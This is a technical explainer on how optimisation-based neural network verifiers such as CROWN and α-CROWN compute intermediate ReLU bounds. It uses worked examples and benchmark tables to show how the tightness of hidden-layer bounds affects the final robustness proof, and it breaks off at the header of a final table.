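# Tightness of intermediate bounds in optimisation-based neural network verification

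## What a verifier computes and why hidden-layer bounds matter

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. In the standard case, the network classifies images, and the task is to prove that changing each pixel of a correctly labelled image by at most a small amount ε never changes the label. Testing many images doesn't prove this, because the range contains infinitely many. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change that caused the network to misclassify it. An exhaustive search then found a change that caused the network to classify the digit as a two.

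The networks considered here consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) to get a value z, and applies an activation function to z. Most verification work concerns the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

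A property of the output can usually be reduced to the sign of one number. The verifier appends a linear layer to the network so that it computes a single value f(x), which is positive exactly when the property holds at x. For a classifier, f is the score of the right label minus the score of one other label, so ten classes give nine such functions to check. The property holds over the whole input region if f(x) > 0 for every x in it. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) describes the usual way to check this, which is to minimise f over the region and compare the minimum with 0.

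In practice a verifier rarely finds that smallest value and instead computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is above 0, the property holds. If it is below 0, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, call this kind of method sound but incomplete. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, scores an inconclusive result very differently from a wrong one. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150.

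To bound f, the verifier first computes lower and upper bounds, l and u, on every hidden neuron's z. These intermediate bounds limit how tight the bound on f can be.

### Why not compute the exact minimum

The verification problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued this in *Reluplex* by encoding 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a formula, with each clause requiring at least one of three listed variables (or negated variables) to be true. Their proof had gaps, including a component that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1 but accepted every value in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the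 proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Their construction is short enough to give here, with the sign arranged so that the property is f > 0. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and

f(x) = n/2 − Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| + Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ adds up the three entries of clause j, counting a negated variable as 1 − xᵢ. Two ReLUs produce each absolute value, so the hidden layer has 2n + m neurons. The part n/2 − Σ|xᵢ − ½| is never negative, and it reaches 0 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. At such a point the remaining sum is 0 only if every clause contains a true entry. So f touches 0 exactly at the satisfying assignments, and a proof of f > 0 is a proof that the formula has none.

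Later work shows that most simplifications of the problem leave it hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result for networks with one hidden layer and one output to any threshold and any input region that contains an open set. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They also show that no method does essentially better in the worst case than enumerating all the regions on which the network is linear, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions grows like n to the power (ℓ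 − 1)d.

However, Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Each ReLU has two phases, active (it outputs z) and inactive (it outputs 0), and fixing every phase leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve. With k ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of phases to check. The difficulty therefore comes from ReLUs whose phase is undecided, and intermediate bounds can decide phases. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole input region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive on the whole region. Only an unstable neuron, one with l < 0 < u, adds to the combinations.

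### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gets l and u with the least computation, by pushing intervals through the network layer by layer. If the intervals entering a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the intervals leaving it have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the layer's weights, b is its bias and |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. According to Gowal and colleagues, IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

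In a small example network, the inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Two ReLUs give y1 = max(0, z1) and y2 = max(0, z2), and the next layer computes z3 = y1 + y2 and z4 = y1 − y2. IBP bounds z1 and z2 within [−2, 2], so y1 and y2 lie in [0, 2]. It then bounds z3 within [0, 4] and z4 within [−2, 2].

The upper bound of 4 for z3 is twice the true maximum. y1 and y2 cannot both equal 2, because that would require x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2, and therefore x1 = 2, but x1 is at most 1. If both ReLUs are active, z3 = 2·x1, which is at most 2; if only one is active, z3 is also at most 2. IBP misses this because it keeps separate intervals for y1 and y2, which don't record how the two vary together, and it loses information in the same way at every further layer.

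### The triangle relaxation

A better method keeps some of the dependence on the inputs, but the kink in the ReLU makes this difficult. The graph of an unstable ReLU is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). A verifier replaces this graph with a simpler region that contains it, called a relaxation. Any bound that holds on the whole region also holds for the real ReLU, so the result stays sound.

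The smallest convex region containing the graph is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its upper side is the line

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

its two lower sides are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and its area is |l|u/2. This is the triangle relaxation, also called the Planet relaxation. Lu and Kumar compare it with two looser choices, a plain box and a strip between two parallel lines. For l = −2 and u = 2, the box has area 8, the strip 4 and the triangle 2. The box and the strip lead to closed formulas for the output bound, while the triangle needs an iterative solver. All of them take l and u as given, so the verifier must have intermediate bounds before it can build any relaxation at all.

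For a stable neuron there is nothing to relax: the ReLU is a straight line over [l, u] and the verifier uses that line.

### Backsubstitution

Backsubstitution, the method behind the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps only one upper and one lower line for each unstable neuron. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, since every such line never rises above the ReLU.

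To bound a neuron from above, the verifier writes it as a linear function of the previous layer's outputs y. It replaces each y with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The expression is then linear in that layer's z values, which are linear in the outputs of the layer before. The verifier repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain, then takes the expression's maximum over the input box. Lower bounds work the same way, with the lines swapped and the minimum taken instead.

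In the example both first-layer neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. For z3 both coefficients are positive:

z3 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which IBP cannot take into account, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still above the true maximum of 2 because the upper line is loose. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both z values are 1 and both ReLUs output 1, but the line allows 1.5 for each. The full triangles allow the same values, so a linear program over them also gives a bound of 3.

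For z4 = y1 − y2 the second coefficient is negative, and the slope α of the line under y2 enters:

z4 ≤ (z1/2 + 1) − α·z2 = (½ − α)x1 + (½ + α)x2 + 1.

The largest value over the box is 2 with α = 0, which is exact, and 3 with α = 1. Any slope up to ½ gives 2, and beyond that the bound rises steadily. By symmetry, the lower bound is −2 for slope 0 and −3 for slope 1. Slope 1 is therefore a bad choice here, because it makes the backsubstitution bounds looser than the [−2, 2] that IBP found with almost no computation.

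Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN chooses the bounding lines separately for each neuron. They show that the earlier method Fast-Lin is a special case of CROWN. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient steps to improve the output bound.

### How looseness travels to later layers

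A verifier of this type goes through the network from front to back. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, lay out the order for their C++ implementation. An IBP pass gives first bounds for all neurons and shows which ones may be unstable. Next, a separate backsubstitution pass starts from each hidden layer that has possibly unstable neurons and tightens its l and u. A last pass starts from the output and produces the bound on f. (For the first linear layer over an input box the IBP bounds are already exact, so the program skips that pass.)

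Each pass depends on the ones before it. The bounds of layer k determine the upper lines over that layer's ReLUs, those lines are used to compute the bounds of layer k + 1, and so on. A loose bound at layer k can therefore make the verifier treat stable neurons as unstable, and it raises the upper line over neurons that were already unstable. At z = 0, the height of that line is u|l|/(u − l), while the true output is 0.

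The example shows both effects. With slope 1 throughout, the lower bound of z3 is z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2, although z3 is a sum of two ReLUs and so never negative. The neuron therefore counts as unstable, when slope 0 would have proved it stable. To show the effect of the line's height, we add an output f = 2.25 − max(0, z4) to the network. Since z4 never exceeds 2, the true minimum of f is 0.25 and the property holds.

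Suppose the pass for the hidden layer used slope 0 and found z4 in [−2, 2]. The upper line over the new ReLU is z4/2 + 1, so f ≥ 1.25 − z4/2. The last pass, again with slope 0, bounds z4 by 2 and arrives at f ≥ 0.25, which proves the property. Now suppose the hidden pass used slope 1 and found [−3, 3]. The line is z4/2 + 1.5, so f ≥ 0.75 − z4/2, and the best the last pass can do is −0.25. The last pass still uses the good slope, and still finds that z4 is at most 2. That comes too late, because the earlier bounds had already placed the line. (A verifier that kept the IBP interval wherever it was tighter would escape this particular trap. In deeper layers IBP is usually far too loose to help.)

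A network has many hidden bounds, two for each hidden neuron, and each takes computation. Lu and Kumar note that for this reason verifiers mostly used rough estimates for the hidden layers and focused on the output bound, which decides whether the property is proved. This is sensible as long as rough hidden bounds don't make the output bound too loose, and the example shows one way they can.

### Four ways to measure tightness

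Papers in this field report tightness in different units. Four are common, and each is blind to something.

Width, u − l, is the simplest measure of tightness, but it ignores where zero lies. The bounds [1, 101] are very wide, but a neuron with these bounds is stable, so relaxing it adds no error. The intervals [−0.1, 9.9] and [−5, 5] have the same width, but their triangle relaxations have areas of about 0.5 and 12.5.

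Relaxation area accounts for the position of zero but ignores how the rest of the network uses the neuron. In the example, the region between the upper line and the lower line αz has area 4 for every α from 0 to 1, but the bound on z4 is 2 when α = 0 and 3 when α = 1. Area also describes only one neuron at a time, so it can't reflect the fact that z1 and z2 are never both 2.

The number of unstable neurons matters most for a complete verifier, which can prove or disprove every property given enough time, usually by splitting unstable neurons into their two phases (branch and bound) or by integer programming. The count doesn't reflect how tight the neurons' bounds are. For example, z4 counts as one unstable neuron whether its bounds are [−2, 2] or [−3, 3], but only [−2, 2] was tight enough to prove the property.

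"Tightness" should mean the gap between a bound and the exact value. Computing that gap in general requires solving the same NP-hard problem, so researchers can only measure it on small networks or estimate it. Exact bounds on the hidden neurons do not guarantee a tight bound on the output. In the example, the bounds on z1 and z2 are exact, but the bound on z3 is still 3 when the exact value is 2.

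These measures can give conflicting results on real benchmarks. In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) computed hidden bounds with five methods for 85 verification problems on handwritten-digit networks with up to seven layers. They then passed the bounds to an integer-programming solver, with 20 minutes in total for each problem. Two of the methods, OBBT and OBBT-RH, need much more computation than backsubstitution. OBBT solves a separate integer program for the minimum and the maximum of each hidden neuron, and OBBT-RH does the same on a window of a few layers. The first three columns below are averages, and the third is the lower bound on f from a linear relaxation that uses the hidden bounds.

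| Hidden bounds from | Unstable neurons | Width | Lower bound on f | Problems settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 633.5 | 2028.4 | −25,232 | 37 |
| CROWN | 301.6 | 96.2 | −1,169 | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269.4 | 53.5 | −578 | 61 |
| OBBT | 102.1 | 12.9 | −0.64 | 79 |
| OBBT-RH | 101.8 | 12.4 | −24.8 | 80 |

Much tighter hidden bounds go with a much better output bound and more settled problems, but smaller differences in tightness don't follow this pattern consistently. OBBT-RH has slightly fewer unstable neurons and slightly narrower intervals than OBBT, but a clearly worse bound on f. It still settles one more problem, with less total computing time. In theory, OBBT can't be looser than OBBT-RH, because its programs contain more of the network, but these larger programs probably ran out of time more often. α-CROWN beats CROWN on all three measures of tightness but settles one fewer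 problem. A difference of one problem in 85 is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that slightly narrower intervals let a verifier prove more.

### A fixed network or a trainable one

One can tighten the bounds by adjusting either the network's weights or the relaxation. Once the network is finished, the weights are fixed and the verifier can choose only the relaxation: the slopes, the order of the passes, and how much work to spend on each neuron. These choices don't change any neuron's exact range, but at best bring the proved bounds closer to it. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, optimises intermediate and final bounds jointly, according to its team's description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

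Training can change the weights, and with them the exact ranges and the function the network computes. In the example, adding a bias of 2 to z1 would put it in [0, 4], which would make it stable and eliminate its relaxation error. No choice of slope can do that, but the new network may classify worse. Dvijotham and colleagues describe extending verification to more kinds of networks and producing networks that are easy to verify as complementary aims.

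The same bounding method can be loose on one network and tight on another, depending on how each was trained. Gowal and colleagues found interval bound propagation (IBP) loose on arbitrary networks. Training networks on a loss computed from the IBP bounds made those bounds tight, and in 2018 this approach outperformed methods that used more precise relaxations.

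## How optimising the output bound changes the hidden bounds

CROWN uses a fixed rule to set the slope of the linear lower bound on each unstable ReLU. In the version that LeCates and Wu give, the slope is 1 if u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. The rule uses only the neuron's own interval, and it gives poor slopes in the running example. Both first-layer neurons have the interval [−2, 2], so both get slope 1, which led to the loose interval [−3, 3] for z4. If the last pass also uses slope 1, the lower bound on f = 2.25 − max(0, z4) is −0.75, although the true minimum is 0.25.

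*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the rule with the optimisation now known as α-CROWN. It maximises only the lower bound on f, so the hidden bounds get tighter only if tightening them improves the output bound.

### The algorithm

Let α stand for all the slopes together, and let L(x, α) be the linear function of the input that backsubstitution arrives at. For any slopes between 0 and 1, f(x) ≥ L(x, α) on the whole input region. α-CROWN looks for

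max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)).

When the region is a box, the inner minimum has a closed form, because each input takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. Only the slopes have to be found by search.

1. Run CROWN once with the fixed rule to get starting slopes.
2. Compute the bounds with the current slopes, ending with the bound on f.
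3. Differentiate the bound on f with respect to every slope, using the same software that computes gradients for training, and move each slope a step in the direction that raises the bound.
4. Clip the slopes: any slope below 0 becomes 0 and any slope above 1 becomes 1.
5. If this is the best bound on f so far, store it with its slopes. Then go back to step 2, until the steps run out or the bound is above 0.

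Every pass produces a valid bound, whatever the slopes, so the verifier can stop at any point. Step 5 is there because a gradient step can overshoot and make the bound worse. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps on the original problem and up to 10 on each subproblem of branch and bound, stopping early once the bound passed 0 or stopped improving.

Upper and lower bounds need separate slopes because the best slope for one can be bad for the other. When there are several properties to prove, such as the nine for a ten-class classifier, the usual objective is the sum of their bounds. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) describe the method this way in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, and LeCates and Wu use the same sum in Luna. All the properties then share the same hidden bounds, and the gradient for those bounds is the sum of the gradients from each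 property.

### Fixed hidden bounds and joint optimisation

In step 2, the verifier can compute the hidden bounds once, keep them fixed, and repeat only the last pass, which starts from the output. Or it can recompute the hidden bounds at every optimisation step, with their own slopes among the variables. This second version, called joint optimisation, takes much more computation per step because each hidden layer needs its own backward pass, which carries back one expression for every unstable neuron in that layer. Kern and colleagues note that this recursion makes the running time grow with the square of the number of layers.

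If z4 keeps its interval [−3, 3] in the example, then f ≥ 0.75 − z4/2, as before. If the lower bound on y2 has slope α, the last pass gives z4 an upper bound equal to the larger of 2 and 1 + 2α. Lowering α from 1 to ½ therefore raises the lower bound on f from −0.75 to −0.25, and no slope raises it further.

Joint optimisation adjusts a second slope, β, the slope under y2 in the earlier pass that computes u for z4. That pass gives u = max(2, 1 + 2β). At the start both slopes are 1, and the derivative of the bound on f with respect to each is −1. One step of size 0.5 moves both to ½. Then u = 2, the last pass also bounds z4 by 2, and f ≥ 0.25, which proves the property.

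After this step the interval for z4 is [−3, 2]. Slopes of ½ or less in the pass for the lower limit would give the exact interval [−2, 2], but the bound on f would still be 0.25. The derivatives show why the optimiser has tightened only the upper limit.

### When a hidden bound receives gradient

Suppose the last pass reaches an unstable ReLU, with limits l < 0 < u, and the output's coefficient on it is w.

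If w is negative, a lower bound on f needs an upper bound on the ReLU, so the verifier uses the upper line y ≤ sz + t, where

s = u/(u − l) and t = −ul/(u − l).

The derivatives of the intercept t are l²/(u − l)² with respect to u and −u²/(u − l)² with respect to l. The intercept therefore falls when either limit moves towards zero, by an amount that depends on where zero lies in the interval. For a neuron with the interval [−0.1, 9.9], the derivative is 0.0001 in u and −0.98 in l. Nearly all the reduction comes from raising the lower limit, which is already close to zero, the point at which the neuron becomes stable.

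The slope s also depends on the limits, with derivatives |l|/(u − l)² in u and u/(u − l)² in l. Its effect depends on z. Let Z be the value that the rest of the substitution gives z at the worst-case input, the one that minimises L. The neuron contributes w(sZ + t) to the output bound, and the derivatives of this contribution are

- with respect to u: w|l|(Z − l)/(u − l)²
- with respect to l: −wu(u − Z)/(u − l)².

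With w negative and Z strictly between l and u, the derivative in u is negative and the derivative in l is positive, so lowering u and raising l both improve the output bound. If Z = u, the derivative in l is zero, because the upper line always passes through (u, u) and moving l tilts the line without changing its height there. In the example, Z = u = 3 at the start and Z = u = 2 after the step, so l received no gradient either time. If the verifier first optimises the last pass, so that Z = 2 while the interval is still [−3, 3], the derivatives of the bound on f are −5/12 in u and 1/12 in l. Both limits then tighten, though u receives five times as much gradient as l.

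If w is positive, the verifier uses the lower line αz, which does not contain l or u, so the neuron's own bounds have no effect on this part of the calculation as long as it stays unstable. Proving the neuron stable would not help here either, because the line for a stable ReLU has slope 0 or 1, and the optimiser can already choose either. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which adds the constraints from branch and bound to this method, states the same division as a lemma: a free slope appears only where the neuron is unstable and its coefficient is not negative, and the bounds and weights determine everything else.

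Changing one sign in the example gives f = 2.25 + max(0, z4), again with z4 in [−3, 3]. The fixed rule gives the new ReLU's lower bound a slope of 1, so f ≥ 2.25 − 3 = −0.75. The derivative of this bound with respect to the slope is −3, so an update with a step size of 0.5 takes the slope below 0, and clipping sets it to 0. The bound becomes f ≥ 2.25, which is the exact minimum, even though z4 still has the loose interval [−3, 3] because no gradient ever reached it.

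This split by sign applies only to the last hidden layer. A neuron in an earlier layer also feeds later hidden neurons, and the verifier computes both a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each of those. If the weight between the two neurons is positive, the pass for the later neuron's u uses the earlier neuron's upper line. If the weight is negative, the pass for the later neuron's l uses that line. In both cases, one of the later neuron's limits depends on the earlier neuron's interval. If that limit receives gradient, the gradient can reach the earlier neuron through it, even when all the earlier neuron's other effects on f go through lower lines. These paths don't exist when the hidden bounds are fixed.

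The split is also specific to the ReLU. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, LeCates and Wu describe a lower line that passes through the curve at z = u whenever the interval contains zero. With this line, u affects the result even when the coefficient is positive.

In Luna, too, the gradient reaches the hidden bounds only through the output. LeCates and Wu argue against adding an explicit tightness term to the objective, but they report no experiment with one. The example with the plus sign supports their argument, since tightening z4 would be wasted effort there. However, the gradient alone may not find every hidden bound worth tightening, because it measures only the gain from a small change at the current slopes.

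### Why this can beat a linear program

With the same hidden bounds, backsubstitution with the best slopes gives the same output bound as a linear program over the triangle relaxations. The linear program keeps both lower sides of each triangle, while backsubstitution keeps one line, but choosing that line's slope well makes up for the missing side. This follows from an earlier result, cited by Xu and colleagues, that the slopes correspond to the linear program's dual variables, which are the weights on its constraints in the proof of optimality. Gradient steps may stop short of the best slopes, so α-CROWN can at most match the linear program when both use the same hidden bounds.

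The advantage of joint optimisation comes from the hidden bounds. A linear program needs l and u as fixed numbers to define the upper side of each triangle. If they were variables, the constraints would multiply unknowns together and the program would no longer be linear. Joint optimisation can vary l and u because it needs only derivatives.

In the example, the linear program built on [−3, 3] for z4 can at best show that z4 ≤ 2 and hence that max(0, z4) ≤ 2.5. Its bound on f is −0.25, the same as with the best slopes in the last pass, while joint optimisation reaches 0.25. A linear program built on the improved interval would also give 0.25, so the looser bound comes from the interval used to build the program. One could also use linear programming to compute the hidden bounds first, which would give [−2, 2] here but require solving one program per bound.

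Xu and colleagues plot the same comparison over 200 gradient steps. They first computed hidden bounds with the fixed rule and built a linear program on them, which gave a much tighter output bound than CROWN did. α-CROWN passed the linear program's bound early in the run. They then built a new linear program on the optimised hidden bounds, which gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN's. The difference between the two linear programs is their most direct evidence that joint optimisation usefully improves hidden bounds, because the programs differ only in those bounds. The second program's small improvement over α-CROWN also shows that the gradient steps had not quite found the best slopes.

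Joint optimisation is a harder search problem because its objective is not concave in the slopes, so gradient steps can stop at a local optimum. LeCates and Wu offer this as an explanation for differences between their tool and an older one on the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The two tools gave nearly identical output widths on most instances but differed more where the widths were below about 1. Those instances belong to two properties where the competing outputs are close in value. LeCates and Wu suggest that the objective is nearly flat there, so small differences in implementation lead the tools to different optima.

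### Hidden bounds can loosen between steps

The algorithm does not guarantee that a hidden bound improves at each step. A bound can loosen because a step overshoots, or because the gradient points towards a looser bound. The derivative with respect to l changes sign when Z > u. This can happen because the last pass uses different slopes from the pass that computed u, and may allow z a value that the earlier pass ruled out.

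Suppose the hidden pass in the example gives u = 2 while the last pass still has slope 1, so that Z = 3. Lowering l from −2 to −3 then improves the lower bound on f = 2.25 − max(0, z4) from −0.25 to −0.15, because the looser interval gives a flatter upper line, which is lower beyond z = u. Both bounds are sound, and the effect disappears once the last pass also limits z4 to 2. Until then, gradient steps lower l and so loosen the interval.

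A proved hidden bound remains valid at later steps because the input region doesn't change, so the verifier can keep the highest l and the lowest u it has found for each neuron. Luna does this by clamping each newly computed hidden bound to the best one so far. An ordinary clamp would return the stored bound whenever the new one was looser, and the slopes behind the new bound would then receive no gradient. LeCates and Wu use a straight-through clamp, which the gradient calculation ignores, so the slopes continue to update.

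auto_LiRPA, the Python library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN, saves the slopes and bounds from the best step by default, according to the *Bound Options* page of its documentation. Saving starts only after half of the steps, so a 20-step run saves nothing from the first ten. The same page lists joint optimisation as off by default, which means that the library fixes the hidden bounds and optimises only those of the last layer. The α,β-CROWN team, by contrast, describes the verifier as optimising both together.

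auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* lists two ways to pass in hidden bounds from outside. Bounds passed as `interm_bounds` replace the calculation for the layers they name. Bounds passed as `reference_bounds` do not: the library recomputes the hidden bounds anyway, compares the two, and uses the tighter. The documentation does not specify whether the library makes such a comparison between its own optimisation steps, or whether a hidden bound may loosen from one step to the next.

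### Shared and separate slopes

A slope belongs to an unstable neuron, but many passes use that neuron. Each pass computes a bound for one target, which is a neuron or an output, and different targets can need different slopes.

To see this, add a third neuron to the first layer of the example, z0 = x1 − x2 + 2. It lies in [0, 4], so it is always active and y0 = z0. In the next layer, take z3 = y1 + y2 as before and a new neuron z5 = y2 − y0. The true minima are 0 for z3 and −2 for z5. Suppose the slope under y1 is 0 and the slope under y2 is α. Then backsubstitution gives

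z3 ≥ −2α and z5 ≥ −4 + 2α.

A slope of 0 gives an exact bound for z3 but one that is 2 too low for z5, and a slope of 1 does the reverse. The two errors add up to 2 for any shared slope. Both bounds are exact when each target has its own slope.

Separate slopes take up a lot of memory. In a network with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, all unstable, each neuron in the second layer needs 1,000 slopes, each in the third needs 2,000, and each in the fourth needs 3,000. The total is 6 million, or 12 million with separate sets for upper and lower limits. Sharing slopes among all the targets in a layer reduces the 12 million to 12,000. The number of separate slopes grows with the square of the layer width, so the problem is worst in convolutional networks for images, where a layer can have tens of thousands of neurons. Two hidden layers of 30,000 unstable neurons would need 1.8 billion slopes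 for upper and lower limits, or 7.2 gigabytes at four bytes each, not counting gradients and optimiser state.

auto_LiRPA uses separate slopes by default and has an option to share them within each target layer. The documentation recommends sharing for very large models and warns that it makes the bounds slightly looser, without giving figures. Luna keeps separate slopes for different targets too. Both tools reduce the count by giving slopes only to unstable neurons, so tighter hidden bounds also save some memory.

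### Measured gains

Xu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between fixed and optimised slopes, because they ran their complete verifier with each. The three networks, Base, Wide and Deep, have between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs and classify CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes). Each problem is to prove that the network never gives one particular wrong label. The Base problems fall into three groups by how long an older verifier took on them. Both versions in the table split many subproblems in parallel, with a limit of one hour per problem. The times are averages in seconds.

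| Problems | Fixed-rule slopes | Optimised slopes | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, easy | 587.1 | 11.9 | 50 times |
| Base, medium | 1,470.0 | 42.0 | 35 times |
| Base, hard | 3,013.6 | 633.9 | 4.8 times |
| Wide | 3,457.3 | 375.2 | 9.2 times |
| Deep | 2,998.5 | 81.6 | 37 times |

With fixed-rule slopes, the verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, an older verifier that solves a linear program for every subproblem. Optimising the slopes made it 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, even without parallel splitting. The average times with fixed-rule slopes on the hard, Wide and Deep problems are close to the one-hour limit, so many of those runs probably hit it, and the true speed-ups there are likely to be larger.

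These large gains are in the time taken by the whole search, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better hidden bounds from that of better slopes in the last pass. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues on digit networks gives more direct evidence about the hidden bounds. The average width of the hidden bounds under α-CROWN was little more than half that under CROWN, but α-CROWN left only about a tenth fewer neurons unstable.

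Luna provides a more recent comparison, between two implementations of α-CROWN. LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 optimisation steps and a step size of 0.5 for both. On a GPU, both tools finished every instance. Luna's average output widths were smaller on six sets, equal on four and larger on one. Most differences were small, such as 863.74 against 879.27 on ACAS Xu and 293.12 against 303.24 on a set of networks with a lattice structure. The largest relative difference, about 10 per cent, was on a set of approximated controllers, where Luna's average width was 43.44 and auto_LiRPA's was 48.35.

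Luna was also faster than auto_LiRPA on all 11 sets, by factors of about 1.5 to 3.8. Part of the difference is start-up time, which is about half a second for Luna and nearly five seconds for auto_LiRPA and matters most on small networks. On the larger CIFAR-100 image networks, Luna took 13.3 seconds on average and auto_LiRPA took 25.4, and both had the same average width of 4.23.

Apart from the number and size of the steps, each tool ran with its default settings. If auto_LiRPA's defaults were the ones in its documentation, it kept the hidden bounds fixed while Luna optimised them jointly. The small differences in width would then suggest that joint optimisation does little to tighten the output bound on most of these benchmarks, at least in 20 steps. This is uncertain because LeCates and Wu list different hidden bounds during optimisation as just one possible cause of the differences,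 alongside the order of operations and how each tool accumulates gradients. They measured the widths of the output bounds but not of the hidden ones, and they did not run Luna with its hidden bounds fixed, which would have settled the question.

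## Whether the tightest relaxation of each neuron gives the best output bound

CROWN's fixed rule (slope 1 if u ≥ |l|, otherwise 0) gives each unstable neuron the lower line that leaves the least area between that line and the upper line. DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, also minimises area, and Kern and colleagues list several later verifiers that do the same. Such a rule tightens each neuron's relaxation separately, without taking the output into account. It gives good starting slopes, but they can be the wrong final choice, and under this rule tighter hidden bounds can even make the output bound worse.

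### Why the rule minimises area

The area between two straight lines over [l, u] is the width of the interval times the gap between the lines at its midpoint, (l + u)/2. The upper line is fixed, so the least area goes to the lower line that is highest at the midpoint. The line αz has height α(l + u)/2 there. If the midpoint is positive, which means u > |l|, slope 1 is best, and if it is negative, slope 0 is best. If it is exactly zero, as for the [−2, 2] neurons in the running example, every slope gives the same area. Written out, the area is

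(u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2,

which is |l|(u − l)/2 for slope 1 and u(u − l)/2 for slope 0.

So the rule compares the lines' heights only at the midpoint of the interval, whereas the output bound depends on the line's height at the value z takes for the worst-case input. Area is a good guide when that value is near the midpoint, but when it is near one end of the interval, the line with the least area may not give the best output bound.

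CROWN's rule still improved on Fast-Lin's, which gave the lower line the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). This makes the area |l|u, which is never less than the area under CROWN's rule. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* reports certified radii up to 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin's (the certified radius is the largest ε for which the verifier proves that the label can't change). It attributes most of the gain to choosing the lines separately for each neuron.

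### A tighter interval with a worse bound

Let f = ReLU(z) + ReLU(2 − z). Its minimum is 2, which it takes for every z from 0 to 2. If z lies in [−1, 1.2], then 2 − z is always positive, so the second ReLU simply outputs 2 − z and only the first one needs relaxing:

f ≥ αz + 2 − z = 2 − (1 − α)z.

The right-hand side is smallest at z = u, so the bound is 2 − (1 − α)u.

On [−1, 1.2] the rule selects slope 1, which gives the exact bound f ≥ 2. On the smaller region [−1, 0.8] it selects slope 0, because the area is then 0.72 instead of 0.90, and the bound weakens to f ≥ 1.2. The line with slope 0 is slightly higher at the midpoint, z = −0.1, but the worst case is at z = 0.8, where the line with slope 1 is higher by 0.8. The verifier would therefore prove the property f > 1.5 on the larger region but fail to prove it on the smaller region inside it.

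The same thing can happen when only a hidden bound changes. Suppose a hidden neuron z has a true range of [−1, 0.8], and the verifier replaces a loose interval of [−1, 1.2] with the exact one. The bound on f then falls from 2 to 1.2.

Fast-Lin doesn't have this problem. Its bound rises from 1.45 to 1.56 when the interval shrinks, so on [−1, 0.8] it gives a better bound than the rule even though its relaxation has a larger area (0.80). α-CROWN does better than both. The derivative of its bound with respect to the slope is u, which is positive, so gradient steps raise the slope to 1 on either interval. Starting from slope 0 on [−1, 0.8] with a step size of 0.5, the bound goes from 1.2 to 1.52, then 1.84, then 2.

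No rule based only on l and u can fix this, because the best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with z. Changing one sign gives ReLU(z) + ReLU(2 + z), which has a minimum of 1 at z = −1 on both intervals. Its relaxed bound is 1 − α, so slope 0 is now best.

| Interval for z | Slope with least area | Bound on ReLU(z) + ReLU(2 − z), true minimum 2 | Bound on ReLU(z) + ReLU(2 + z), true minimum 1 |
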